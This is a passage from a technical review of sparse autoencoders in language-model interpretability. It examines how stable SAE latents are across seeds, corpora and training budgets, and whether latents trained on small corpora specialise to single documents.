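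Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that this shows how instability can arise, but does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. Even a random region with about 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of the squared length of an average direction, so some of the agreement between SAEs would be expected by chance.

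The direction of a latent does not show where the latent fires. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have the same direction and never fire on the same token, or fire in perfect proportion and have perpendicular directions. A latent that fires on tenants in a single lease could therefore perfectly match a general tenant latent in direction.

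Their own method compares activations and can split a latent's match among several partners, in proportion to its squared activation. For instance, two SAEs trained on a tiny model of children's stories each had a latent whose top words were "mom", "dad" and "my". The match covered 98.75% of one latent but only 54.76% of the other, which suggests that the second latent is broader. The drawback is that the result depends on the documents used for the comparison. With the same five SAEs, the measured disagreement was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals.

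### Text that the model wrote itself

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs are unstable because their training text is unfamiliar to the language model. They had each model generate its own corpus from only a beginning-of-text marker. They trained two SAEs with different seeds on each corpus and matched their latents one-to-one at a threshold of 0.7. Their percentages measure agreement between two SAEs trained on the same corpus, unlike the corpus rows in Cho's earlier table.

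The first test used two Pythia models that had not learned to follow instructions. Three collections of instructions and answers served as unfamiliar text.

| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model itself | 71.45% | 29.11% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 71.38% | 22.31% |
| Open-Instruct (instructions) | 71.34% | 22.10% |
| FLAN (instructions) | 61.13% | 12.83% |

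The model's own text ranked first in both columns, but for the smaller model its lead over Alpaca and Open-Instruct was about a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to count as a difference with one pair of seeds per corpus. FLAN did clearly worse on both models. It recasts many older datasets as instructions using fixed templates, so repetitive formatting is as plausible a cause of the drop as unfamiliarity.

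A smaller test supports the hypothesis more directly. When Pythia 2.8B's SAEs were trained on text generated by Pythia 1.4B instead of its own, agreement fell from 29.11% to 22.88%. When Pythia 1.4B's SAEs were trained on text generated by Pythia 2.8B, agreement fell from 71.45% to 68.87%.

However, the hypothesis failed against ordinary web text. Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2, Gemma 2B and three Llama models. Agreement was lower with the model's own text than with the Pile in all five models, and lower than with FineWeb in all but GPT-2, where it was 52.58% with the model's own text and 52.09% with FineWeb. They attribute the result to the diversity of web text, which they think is wide enough to cover what the models know. If so, a corpus of familiar but narrow text may have no advantage.

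Agreement also fell steeply in the larger models, to about 10% in Llama 3.1 8B, whatever the corpus. Comparing corpora there would reveal little, since few latents match even between SAEs trained on the same text.

Cho and colleagues propose another measure of quality, the share of "fake features", which are latents that fire on more than 10% of the tokens in randomly generated sequences. Such sequences have no meaning, so a latent that fires on them this often is probably not tracking a concept. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own text had a smaller share of fake features than those trained on web text.

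This measure finds latents that fire on almost anything. In the GPT-2 SAEs, 48 of 12,288 latents were active on each token, so an average latent fired on about 0.4% of tokens, and the 10% threshold for a fake feature is about 25 times that rate. The measure would miss a document artefact, such as a latent that fired on every token of one lease and nowhere else, because the latent wouldn't fire on random tokens and would count as genuine. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because random tokens don't reproduce the lease's layout, wording or subject. Even on the SAE's own training corpus, the latent would fire on only 5% of tokens if the lease were one of 20 equally long documents.

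### What an unmatched latent can mean

If a latent from an SAE trained on 20 contracts has no match in an SAE trained on web text, it may be an artefact of one contract, or it may represent a real concept with too few examples in the web corpus for the second SAE to learn.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, an SAE trained on the Pile could not give a sparse, interpretable reconstruction of the model's "refusal direction", a direction in activation space linked to declining requests. Training a new SAE on chat data solved the problem. A refusal latent in the chat SAE might well have had no match in the Pile SAE, even though it would have represented something the model uses. Even someone who wants latents to describe the model rather than the text could accept such a gap.

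The same report raises the possibility that the first SAE had split the direction among many latents. The remaining explanation for the unmatched contract latent is likewise that the web SAE may cover the same part of activation space with different axes, or with one broad latent where the contract SAE has several narrow ones. A different random seed alone can produce such a split.

Training a second SAE on the same 20 contracts with a new seed would show whether the latent depends on the SAE's starting weights. If the latent reappears, it could still be a document artefact, because the second SAE is trained to reconstruct the same documents. A latent that covered one whole contract would fire on about 5% of the tokens, roughly ten times as often as the average stable latent in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, so it might reappear with every seed. This is an inference, as none of these experiments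 trained on so few documents.

Finding a matching latent in an SAE trained on another corpus can be more informative than finding none, provided that the two corpora share no documents. Cho left out the comparison between OpenWebText and the Pile because one contains the other. If the contract latent has a close match in an SAE that was not trained on those contracts, and the two latents fire on the same tokens, the wording of one contract probably doesn't fully explain why they fire. Both latents could still be responding to numbered clauses, since web text contains contracts too.

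## The same stream of web text, with one hundredth of the tokens

Two SAEs can also fail to match because one of them trained on too few activations, regardless of which documents they came from. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues measured this effect by training SAEs on samples from a single stream of web text and comparing them with reference SAEs trained on all of it.

The experiments covered three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3-8B) and four types of SAE. The ReLU type uses an L1 penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a batch, so k is the average number of active latents per token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Matryoshka BatchTopK trains nested groups of latents, so the smaller groups must also reconstruct activations by themselves. The SAEs had 16,384 or 65,536 latents.

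The researchers ran the language model on text from FineWeb and collected its activations in a buffer. Each time the buffer refilled, they kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of its contents, which gave training budgets of 5 million, 25 million, 50 million and 500 million activations.

The length of the smaller runs is unclear. Ghosh and colleagues report that every run took the same number of training steps, but also that training used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. These can't both be true, because 500 million activations fill about 244,000 batches and 5 million fill only about 2,400. If the small runs were short, their latents might differ from the reference because of too little training rather than too little data.

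The sparsity figures suggest that the small runs lasted longer than 2,400 steps. In the ReLU SAEs, the L1 penalty rises to full strength over the first 5,000 steps, so a 2,400-step run would end at about half strength. Among the 16,384-latent reference SAEs on Gemma, halving the penalty from 0.06 to 0.03 raises the average number of active latents per token from 84 to 271. The SAE trained on 5 million activations with a penalty of 0.06 averages 83, so it evidently trained under the full penalty. Unless the researchers shortened the warm-up for small runs, they must have reused activations or used smaller batches.

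### Similar reconstruction, different latents

Ghosh and colleagues measured reconstruction by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's version and checking how well the model still predicted the next token:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is its loss when the activations are set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents and k = 80, the score was 0.979 with 5 million activations, 0.985 with 25 million and 0.987 with 500 million. The unrecovered share of the loss was therefore 2.1% with 5 million activations, about 60% more than the 1.3% with 500 million.

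The researchers also tested whether a single latent could identify a given concept. On Gemma, the accuracy of the ReLU SAEs was 0.018 higher with the full 500 million activations than with 5 million. For the BatchTopK SAEs it was 0.022 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Koriagin and colleagues, who held the total amount of training fixed, offer a way to estimate how far repetition can make up for a small pool. If training goes through U unique activations once and then repeats them R times, their fitted formula gives an equivalent number of fresh activations:

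N_eff = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Its fitted value is about 24 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and about 12 for one with 64,000. With the smaller dictionary, 100 passes over 5 million activations are equivalent to about 123 million fresh ones. Further repetition can't raise the equivalent above 1 + R*, or about 25, times the original pool. For 20 documents of 1,000 tokens each, that limit would be about 500,000 fresh activations, although this extrapolates from pools of at least 1 million activations to one of only 20,000. The estimate is also probably too high, because the fit used varied web text.

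The formula predicts only reconstruction. To test whether the small-budget SAEs had learned the same latents as the 500-million-token reference SAE, Ghosh and colleagues matched the two sets of latents. They counted latents as *shared* by essentially the same strict criterion as Paulo and Belrose. A latent has a *counterpart* if the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same latent, however low the similarity.

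| SAE | Counterpart, 5M | Shared, 5M | Shared, 25M | Shared, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ReLU | 76.15% | 28.42% | 41.13% | 47.26% |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 66.61% | 2.20% | 16.94% | 28.86% |
| Qwen, ReLU | 69.85% | 18.58% | 25.19% | 29.51% |
| Qwen, BatchTopK | 66.06% | 1.14% | 8.83% | 18.24% |
| Pythia, ReLU | 73.90% | 23.54% | 29.09% | 32.16% |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 47.19% | 1.72% | 8.37% | 14.86% |

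The shared fraction rises with the budget in every row. For BatchTopK at 5 million activations, it is close to zero on all three models, even though reconstruction is already good.

ReLU SAEs reproduce more of their latents than TopK SAEs do, and Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same pattern across seeds. On GPT-2, 81% of ReLU latents were stable, compared with 52% for a TopK SAE with about as many active latents per token. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89%.

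Ghosh and colleagues don't report how many latents two SAEs would share if both trained on 500 million activations with different seeds, which would give a ceiling for the figures in the table. Paulo and Belrose found 42% for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, so the 14.86% for BatchTopK probably reflects the smaller budget as well as the usual variation between seeds. The comparison is rough because the dictionaries and the amounts of training differ.

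### Why a counterpart can mean so little

If the encoder and decoder matchings were unrelated, they would agree on about one latent in the whole SAE. The 66.61% agreement for Gemma's BatchTopK SAE is therefore far above chance, but its matched decoder directions have an average cosine similarity of only 0.454, an angle of about 63 degrees.

A latent's counterpart only has to be a closer match than the alternatives. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given latent would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. A latent with a similarity of 0.15 would clearly exceed that, although the two directions would still be almost perpendicular.

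Ghosh and colleagues give three examples from ReLU SAEs on Gemma, one each from low, medium and high similarity:

| Similarity | Label in the 5M SAE | Label in the 500M SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | The word "average" and nearby mathematical or statistical expressions | Mathematical formatting, LaTeX code and subscripts |
| 0.4–0.6 | Medical words, especially about cancer, disease and research | Mathematical expressions, code, formatting symbols and lists |
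| 0.8–1.0 | Comparative adjectives and adverbs, often before "than" or "as" | Comparative adjectives and adverbs, often before "than" or "more" |

In the middle row, a latent labelled as medical has a counterpart labelled as formatting. The match is therefore no evidence for the medical label, though it doesn't show that the medical latent responds to formatting either. The researchers chose one pair from each range as an illustration, so the examples can't show how often labels disagree.

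The low and high pairs also have the same position in both SAEs (latent 2782 matches latent 2782, and latent 1507 matches latent 1507). Since the order of latents is arbitrary, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, some latents may match only because they have not moved far from a common starting point. Even latents that never fired in either SAE could count as shared, because they might have kept their starting directions. The figures in the table would then be higher than for SAEs with different seeds.

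Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when more data should lead to the same latents. Take N activations, train one SAE on all of them and another on a fixed random fraction, and write D and D′ for their normalised decoder directions. The distance between the two sets is

d = min over P of ‖D − D′P‖

where P can reorder the latents but not change them. Under four conditions, this distance tends to zero as N grows, and so does the equivalent distance for the encoders. Both SAEs must have the same training objective, their average loss on the sample must approach the average over the whole population of activations, training must find nearly the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents.

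The disagreement between seeds makes the last two conditions doubtful for real SAEs. A small corpus also breaks the condition on average loss, because taking more tokens from the same 20 documents brings the average loss closer to its value for those documents, which may differ from its value for text in general.

### Labels score well at every budget

Latents can have good labels long before they become reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues scored labels with *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs. A language model uses each latent's label to predict which of 14 passages activate it. Two passages are among the latent's strongest, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of the 14 predictions that are correct (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025), whereas Cunningham and colleagues used a correlation.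 If none of the random passages activates the latent, a model that always predicts "none" scores 10 out of 14, or about 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

For Qwen's BatchTopK SAEs, the average score was 0.853 with 5 million activations and 0.852 with 500 million, although only 1.14% of latents were shared between the two budgets. Gemma's BatchTopK SAEs improved from 0.779 to 0.811, a gain of less than half a passage out of 14. Pythia's rose steadily, from 0.713 to 0.793. More data can therefore improve labels, but not reliably, and the gain is small compared with the change in the latents.

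Koriagin and colleagues also found high label scores for SAEs trained on Llama activations with pools of 5 million to 640 million. Their training total was again fixed, at 640 million, so the amount of training can't explain this result.

Within one SAE, labels are somewhat more informative. Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect scores among stable latents as among unstable ones. Given only the label, GPT-5 could also predict with 88% accuracy whether a latent was stable, partly because the labels of unstable latents often described the surface form of words. But SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could also get high label scores, even though very few of their latents were stable. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that another SAE would learn the same latent, and checking directly is much safer.

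### Choosing activations for diversity

Ghosh and colleagues tried choosing activations that differ from each other, instead of sampling at random. They used farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from all those already chosen. If the activations were the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the method started from 0, it would choose 10 next and then 3. The resulting sample contains a larger share of unusual activations than a random sample would.

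Farthest-point sampling gave higher label scores in 79% of comparisons at the same budget. But it also shifted training towards activations with a high norm (long vectors), so diversity may not be the reason. At the 5-million budget on Gemma, the average norm was 28.8% higher than in the full stream, while random sampling left it unchanged.

The resulting SAEs were also sparser when tested. A 16,384-latent BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million Gemma activations with k = 80 had 50.9 active latents per token when the activations were chosen by farthest-point sampling and 79.8 when they were chosen at random. Sparser SAEs tend to have higher label scores anyway. Among ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million random activations from Gemma, the score rose from 0.703 with 1,400 active latents per token to 0.829 with 83. A fair comparison of the sampling methods would match sparsity as well as budget.

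Farthest-point sampling gave worse reconstruction in the same BatchTopK comparison, leaving 4.9% of the loss unrecovered, more than twice as much as random sampling. Ghosh and colleagues do not compare how many latents each method reproduced, so the higher label scores may not come with more reproducible latents.

On a small corpus, farthest-point sampling could increase dependence on single documents. If one document has unusual formatting, its activations may lie far from the rest, and the method would select more of them. In the BERT study, a few sentences with stray quotation marks filled many of the top-ten lists for a similar reason.

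### Few tokens are not few documents

Even the smallest budget in these experiments is very different from a small corpus. Gemma processed the text in contexts of 1,024 tokens, so 500 million tokens fill about 488,000 contexts. Keeping 1% of the tokens leaves about 10 from each context. If 5 million tokens came from 20 long books instead, each book would supply 250,000. By the derivation in the first section, a latent for one book would then save about 25,000 times as much as a latent for one of Gemma's contexts.

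The low figures for shared latents show that an SAE trained on too few activations learns different latents even when its text is extremely varied. They therefore can't be evidence that latents specialise to documents. An SAE trained on 20 documents would be affected by both the shortage of activations and any dependence on the documents themselves.

Separating the effect of fewer tokens from the effect of fewer documents requires an experiment that holds the number of tokens fixed and varies the number of documents. One could take 2 million activations in total from 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 books, split equally among the books, so that each contributes between 100,000 activations (with 20 books) and 100 (with 20,000). All the books should come from one pool and be long enough to supply 100,000 activations, so that length and genre don't change with the number of books. The language model,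 dictionary size, number of training steps and context length should also stay the same.

Existing work shows some ways to spread tokens over documents. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) used only the first 256 tokens of each Wikipedia article. That covers many documents, but the SAE would be trained almost entirely on openings, which tend to follow a common format. Sampling from random positions would be better here. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) took at most 40 entries per article, cut each to 128 tokens, and held out whole articles for testing. The experiment with books also needs whole documents held out.

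The order of the activations matters too. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a buffer of 1 million tokens for mixing documents, which helps keep training stable. If one filled that buffer a book at a time, it would hold only 10 of the 20 books, and the SAE would train on one half of the corpus before the other. Storing and shuffling all 2 million activations would avoid this and take only about 15 GiB for a model the size of Llama-3.1 8B.

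For each number of books, one would train SAEs with different seeds on the same books, and others on a separate set of books. Agreement between SAEs trained on the same books is the baseline. If agreement between SAEs trained on separate sets falls further below that baseline with fewer books, the latents depend on which books the SAE was trained on. Several sets of 20 books would be necessary, because one odd book could otherwise determine the result.

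One could look for single-document latents by running the 20-book SAE on its 20 training books, alongside a 20,000-book SAE whose training set excludes them. Both SAEs will have some latents that fire in only one of the 20 books, because some concepts appear in only one. If the 20-book SAE has many more of these latents, such concepts can't easily explain the excess. Some of the extra latents could still represent real concepts that the 20,000-book SAE didn't learn from its 100 tokens per book, so one would have to test them on new books that contain those concepts.

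## SAEs trained on small collections of documents

Nobody appears to have run that experiment with books, but some researchers have trained SAEs on collections small enough for a single document, author or format to matter. Most of them wanted better latents for a narrow subject, so they rarely checked whether a latent depended on particular documents.

### A few textbooks

In 2024, a researcher compared three ways of getting latents for a narrow subject from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. The training texts were textbooks, grouped into one collection per subject, such as high-school biology or college mathematics. Each collection contained between 1 million and 10 million tokens, or about 5 to 50 long textbooks, assuming 200,000 tokens per book.

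- The *direct* SAE trained from scratch on the textbooks.
- The *fine-tuned* SAE trained on general web text first and then on the textbooks.
- The *specialised* SAE learned to reconstruct only what a general SAE had missed. If the general SAE turns an activation x into g(x), the specialised SAE trains on the difference x − g(x), and the final reconstruction adds the two outputs together.

The direct and fine-tuned SAEs preserved the model's predictions on the textbooks slightly better than the specialised SAE did, but the specialised SAE did better on the other measures. Its latents fired less often on ordinary web text, and their directions were less similar to those of the general SAE. The fine-tuned latents had barely moved from their starting points, so their strongest examples, and therefore their labels, were unchanged.

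Two raters then compared the direct and specialised SAEs without knowing which SAE each latent came from. They took 100 random latents from each of the two mathematics SAEs and described each latent twice, once from its strongest examples in web text and once from its strongest examples in the textbooks. A description scored 0 if it was unrelated to mathematics, 1 if it was loosely related (such as the word "dimension") and 2 if it was strongly related (such as base cases in proofs by induction). Descriptions of the specialised SAE's latents scored higher on average, and the result was similar for biology. The raters also marked the latents they particularly liked, 22 of 200 from the specialised SAEs and 7 of 200 from the direct ones.

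These results are encouraging for anyone who wants latents about mathematics, but they don't rule out latents specific to one mathematics book. Suppose a latent fires on the way one algebra textbook lays out its exercises. It would rarely fire on web text, it would have no close match in the general SAE, and a rater could easily give it a 2, so all three measures that favoured the specialised SAE would also favour this latent.

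The specialised SAE may even be more likely to learn such latents. A general SAE has been trained on plenty of mathematical prose, so it can probably reconstruct what mathematics books have in common. It is less likely to reconstruct what is peculiar to one book, so that would make up a larger share of its reconstruction error. This is an inference from the document-offset derivation, and the experiment did not test it.

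The web examples were a partial check because they showed where a latent fired outside the textbooks. One specialised latent, which the raters linked to associativity (the rule that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c)), never fired on the web text. Web pages seldom discuss associativity, so even a latent that responded to it in general might well not fire there. An algebra textbook from outside the collection would have been a much more informative test.

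The fine-tuned SAE's latents, by contrast, hardly changed, so few of them can have become dedicated to one book, but it also learned little that was new. Someone with only 20 documents might still reasonably start from an existing SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) reuses a pretrained SAE when a dataset is too small to train one from scratch.

### Two matched sets of Wikipedia articles

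In another small experiment, a researcher trained SAEs on Wikipedia articles found by searching for "inuit" and "american". The researcher kept equal numbers of articles and cut the American ones to the average length of the Inuit ones, so the two collections differed by fewer than ten characters in total. A third collection combined them. For each collection, the researcher trained one SAE on DistilGPT2 and another on GPT-Neo-125M, two small language models, making 200 passes over the same activations each time. Each SAE had 3,072 latents, four times the dimension of the activations.

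To label a latent, the researcher averaged its activation on each word in the collection and gave the 20 words with the highest averages to a language model. Another language model then grouped the labels into themes. For most themes, the combined SAE had more latents than one of the separate SAEs and fewer than the other. The researcher had thought that the combined SAE's count might equal the sum of the other two if SAEs were just uncovering the language model's features, and suggested that the result could be evidence of overfitting.

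A simpler explanation is that all three SAEs had the same dictionary size, so the combined one couldn't have twice as many latents. Suppose 300 latents in one SAE and 100 in the other concern families. If the combined SAE divides its latents according to what is in the text, it will have about 200 such latents, even if every one is semantic and would work on any article. This explanation is a little weaker for DistilGPT2, whose SAEs had many latents that never fired and so, in principle, had room for more themes. But a more varied corpus wouldn't necessarily make those spare latents useful.

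The comparison also lacked a second seed. The Inuit and American SAEs would probably have differed somewhat even if both had trained on the same articles, especially in their rarely active latents, which Paulo and Belrose found were the least likely to reappear with a different seed.

The experiment couldn't test for overfitting, which means doing well on the training data and worse on new data, because it had no held-out articles. The researcher read the latents on the same activations that the SAEs had trained on. A list of 20 words also doesn't show which articles the words came from, and that information is needed to recognise a document artefact. One latent, labelled "family", had a list that included "couples", "family", "Council", "clans" and "household". Those words could have come from fifty articles or from one long article about kinship.

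The matching itself introduced a difference, because the researcher chose the longest American articles and then shortened them. The American collection therefore contained only the openings of articles, while the Inuit collection contained whole articles. A latent for the opening or closing sections of an encyclopaedia article could be mistaken for a latent for one of the two subjects.

The labels were also biased. Words for America and "inuit" both appeared in the top-20 lists, but only "inuit" became a theme. The researcher suspects that the labelling models treated American culture as the default. The SAEs may well have overfitted after 200 passes over so little text, but these results don't show whether they did.

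### One data point per document

The SAEs discussed so far were trained on tokens, so a long document supplied many data points. An SAE can also be trained on *document embeddings*, where a language model represents each whole document as a single vector. The incentive to dedicate a latent to a document then no longer grows with the document's length, but the SAE may have more latents than data points.

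In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) trained SAEs of this kind for MonoTM, a method that summarises a corpus as a set of topics. They used three standard collections: 20 Newsgroups (posts from Usenet, an early internet discussion system), Web of Science (abstracts of research papers) and Reuters (news agency stories from the 1980s). Each embedding had 4,096 numbers, and the SAEs had between 64 and 20,480 latents. The largest had more latents than there were posts in 20 Newsgroups or stories in Reuters.

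A language model labelled each latent after reading 10 documents that activated it most, 10 that activated it moderately and 10 that didn't activate it. A second language model then used the label to predict whether the latent was active in each of 60 documents, half of which activated it. A label passed if these predictions had an F1 score of at least 0.8. Always predicting "active" would score 0.67, because it would find every active document but be right only half the time.

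This test requires a latent to fire in at least 30 documents, and MonoTM also excludes latents that fire in fewer than 30. In the sparsest SAEs, at most four latents could fire in each document, so the 12,561 Reuters stories could produce at most 50,244 activations. That is enough for only 1,674 latents to fire in 30 stories each. The table gives this limit for each corpus and the number of labels that passed in a small and a large dictionary.

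| Corpus | Documents | Most latents that could fire in 30 documents | Labels that passed, 2,048 latents | Labels that passed, 20,480 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 12,561 | 1,674 | 277 | 190 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 18,846 | 2,512 | 453 | 307 |
| Web of Science | 46,985 | 6,264 | 686 | 1,254 |

A larger dictionary produced more usable latents for the largest corpus and fewer for the other two. Joh and Yu suggest that the benefit depends on whether the corpus can support the extra latents. The smaller corpora would lose usable latents if a larger dictionary divided them into groups of fewer than 30 documents, which would be a mild form of specialisation. But the corpora also differ in subject and style, and the counts don't show whether the lost latents fired in 29 documents or in one.

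The 30-document rule is a sensible protection against single-document latents, but it doesn't make the label test independent. If a latent fires in exactly 30 documents, the test has to use all of them, including the 20 that the first language model read when it wrote the label. Even when a latent fires in more documents, the test documents come from the corpus the SAE was trained on.

MonoTM holds out 10% of each corpus, but only to stop training at the point where reconstruction error on those documents is lowest. This protects against overfitting in the SAE as a whole, but the average error can be low even if a few hundred latents never fire on the held-out documents.

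Too little data can also make the whole SAE fail on held-out examples. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE with 512 latents on a language model's representations of the numbers from 0 to 500 and a few other ordered sequences, such as months. They held out 10% of the tokens for validation and found that an SAE trained on too little data "fails to generalize" to them, so they kept a dataset dominated by numbers instead of using a smaller, more balanced one.

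Their SAEs nevertheless learned something general. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared the same most important latent. A linear classifier trained separately to detect the last digit found similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71. An SAE trained on a small dataset therefore doesn't necessarily memorise individual examples. However, these examples were single tokens with a strong shared pattern, and 20 documents may have no such pattern.

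### Reporting style in the Reuters latents

Joh and Yu also used keywords in the labels to sort latents that were strongly associated with a topic but whose labels had failed the test. In Reuters, 70.7% of 334 such latents appeared to concern format, register or numbers, compared with 5.4% of 129 in 20 Newsgroups and 3.8% of 26 in Web of Science. Typical Reuters labels described the language of dividend and earnings reports.

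The keyword rules were crude. They counted "conversion" as a sign of formatting, and so classified "Novel materials for photocatalytic energy conversion" as a format latent. They also counted "earnings", "dividend" and "price", although company earnings are one of the corpus's main topics. The true share for Reuters is probably below 70.7%, but one would still expect many register latents in a corpus from one news agency, full of short, formulaic reports.

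A latent may pass the label test without being semantic. One Reuters latent that passed has the label "Comparative financial performance, 'X vs Y' reporting", which describes both a topic and a format. If every earnings report in the corpus uses "vs", finding out which of the two the latent responds to would require a report that compares two years' profits in ordinary sentences.

### Headers, signatures and quoted replies

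20 Newsgroups has a well-known problem of this kind. Each post has a header with the sender's address and other details, and many posts end with a signature or quote earlier posts. A model can use these to predict a post's newsgroup without relying on what the post is about.

*The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, demonstrates this with a simple classifier and four newsgroups, on atheism, religion, graphics and space. Its F1 score was 0.88 on complete posts. Removing headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts lowered the score to 0.77, and removing them from the training posts too left it there. The classifier had relied on how often certain header lines appeared, whether the sender was at a university, and the names of people who posted often.

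In a related example, scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, "caltech" was among the five most important words for the atheism newsgroup. The word came from a participant's email address, which other people quoted in their replies. After filtering, the top five included "people" and "religion" but not "caltech".

Joh and Yu used scikit-learn's version of the dataset, which includes this material by default (*sklearn.datasets.fetch_20newsgroups*), and they don't mention removing it. Details reported in MonoTM suggest that it stayed in. The shortest post has 115 characters, whereas filtering would probably have left some short replies almost empty. A list of typical words for the politics newsgroup begins with "cramer", "optilink" and "clayton", which look like a person's name and a computer's address, and another list includes "edu".

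The SAEs therefore almost certainly trained on embeddings of posts with their metadata. The effect on the latents is less clear, because a header may have little effect on an embedding. Some labels that passed the test mention the medium, such as "Sports scores reported on Usenet newsgroups". One could check by embedding each post with and without its metadata and seeing whether the same latents fire.

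Metadata also weakens the 30-document rule. Suppose someone posted 100 times about gun laws and always used the same signature. A latent for that signature would fire in 100 documents and pass, and its label would probably be "opposition to gun control". The label would predict well where the latent fires within the corpus, since most posts with the signature would be about gun control. But the latent would be an artefact of one author instead of one document, and useless on posts by anyone else.

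If a post is in the training set and a reply that quotes it is in the held-out set, the reply contains training text. A latent that responds to the post's wording may then fire on the reply and appear to generalise. Keeping each discussion thread on one side of the split would prevent this.

### Findings that hold on new text

A finding from an SAE can be true even if the latent behind it is an artefact. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what predicts an outcome, such as which headlines get the most clicks. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selects latents that predict the outcome, and uses a language model to describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

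On headlines, US Congress speeches and restaurant reviews, 45 of 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. Because each hypothesis is a sentence, one can test it on held-out texts without the SAE, by marking which texts contain the concept and comparing their outcomes with those of the other texts.

Movva and colleagues prove a result that links the description to the latent. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something, ignoring its sign. Write Z for the latent being active and Ẑ for the described concept being present. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

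|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ

δ = (1 − m) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Here m is the smaller of two rates: how often the latent fires when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the latent fires. Suppose the latent and the concept each occur in 10% of headlines, both rates are 0.9, and headlines that activate the latent have a click score 0.30 higher than the rest. Then δ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so the concept must be associated with a click score difference of at least 0.19.

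The guarantee applies only to the texts used to measure these rates. If a sushi bar is the only restaurant with food poisoning in a small corpus, a latent for that sushi bar might match "mentions food safety" perfectly. δ would then be zero, and the latent and the description would predict ratings equally well. But the latent might never fire in reviews of other restaurants.

The hypothesis could still pass a test on those reviews, because people give low ratings to restaurants that make them ill. The test would confirm that food safety matters to customers, but not that the SAE had a latent for food safety. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to understand restaurant reviews, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the latent to find unsafe restaurants. The 45 significant hypotheses are therefore good evidence for the method but weak evidence that its latents generalise.

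*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method by selecting latents that predict the outcome after accounting for other variables chosen by the researcher. If one of those variables were the source of each document, a latent that only identified a badly rated restaurant would add little to the prediction. This wouldn't help if a concept appeared in only one source, because its effect couldn't be separated from the effect of the source.

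### No count of single-document latents

No published study appears to have counted the latents that fire in only one document and measured how that number changes with corpus size, so there is very little direct evidence on the main question. The textbook and Wikipedia experiments did not record how many documents each latent fired in, and MonoTM excludes every latent that fires in fewer than 30 documents without reporting how many fire in just one.

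Such a count would be easy to make, but also easy to misread, because a latent can fire in only one document by chance. With D documents, K active latents per document and M latents in total, the average latent fires in DK/M documents. For MonoTM's largest and sparsest SAEs, that average is about 2.5 for Reuters and 9.2 for Web of Science. If latents fired at random, about 21% would fire in exactly one Reuters story, but only about 0.1% in exactly one Web of Science abstract. Reuters, the smaller corpus, would therefore seem to have far more specialised latents even though none had specialised.

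A fair comparison would shrink the dictionary along with the corpus. One could train 20,480 latents on all 46,985 abstracts and 2,048 latents on a random tenth of them, with four active latents per abstract in both cases. Each latent would still fire on an average of 9.2 abstracts. If the smaller SAE still had a much larger share of single-document latents, chance firing could not explain the difference. Since each abstract is one vector, training on many random tenths would take very little compute.

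## SAEs trained on medical text and other single domains

Someone who wants to know how a model handles medicine may choose an SAE trained only on medical text, because its latents could cover distinctions that a general SAE misses. But those latents may represent the kind of text in the corpus as much as medicine itself.

### The case for a narrow corpus

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) argues that an SAE with a fixed number of latents, trained on a broad corpus, has few left for anything specialised, because it reduces its loss most by using them for frequent, generic patterns. The paper cites an SAE with 34 million latents that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but the SAE had latents for only about 60% of them.

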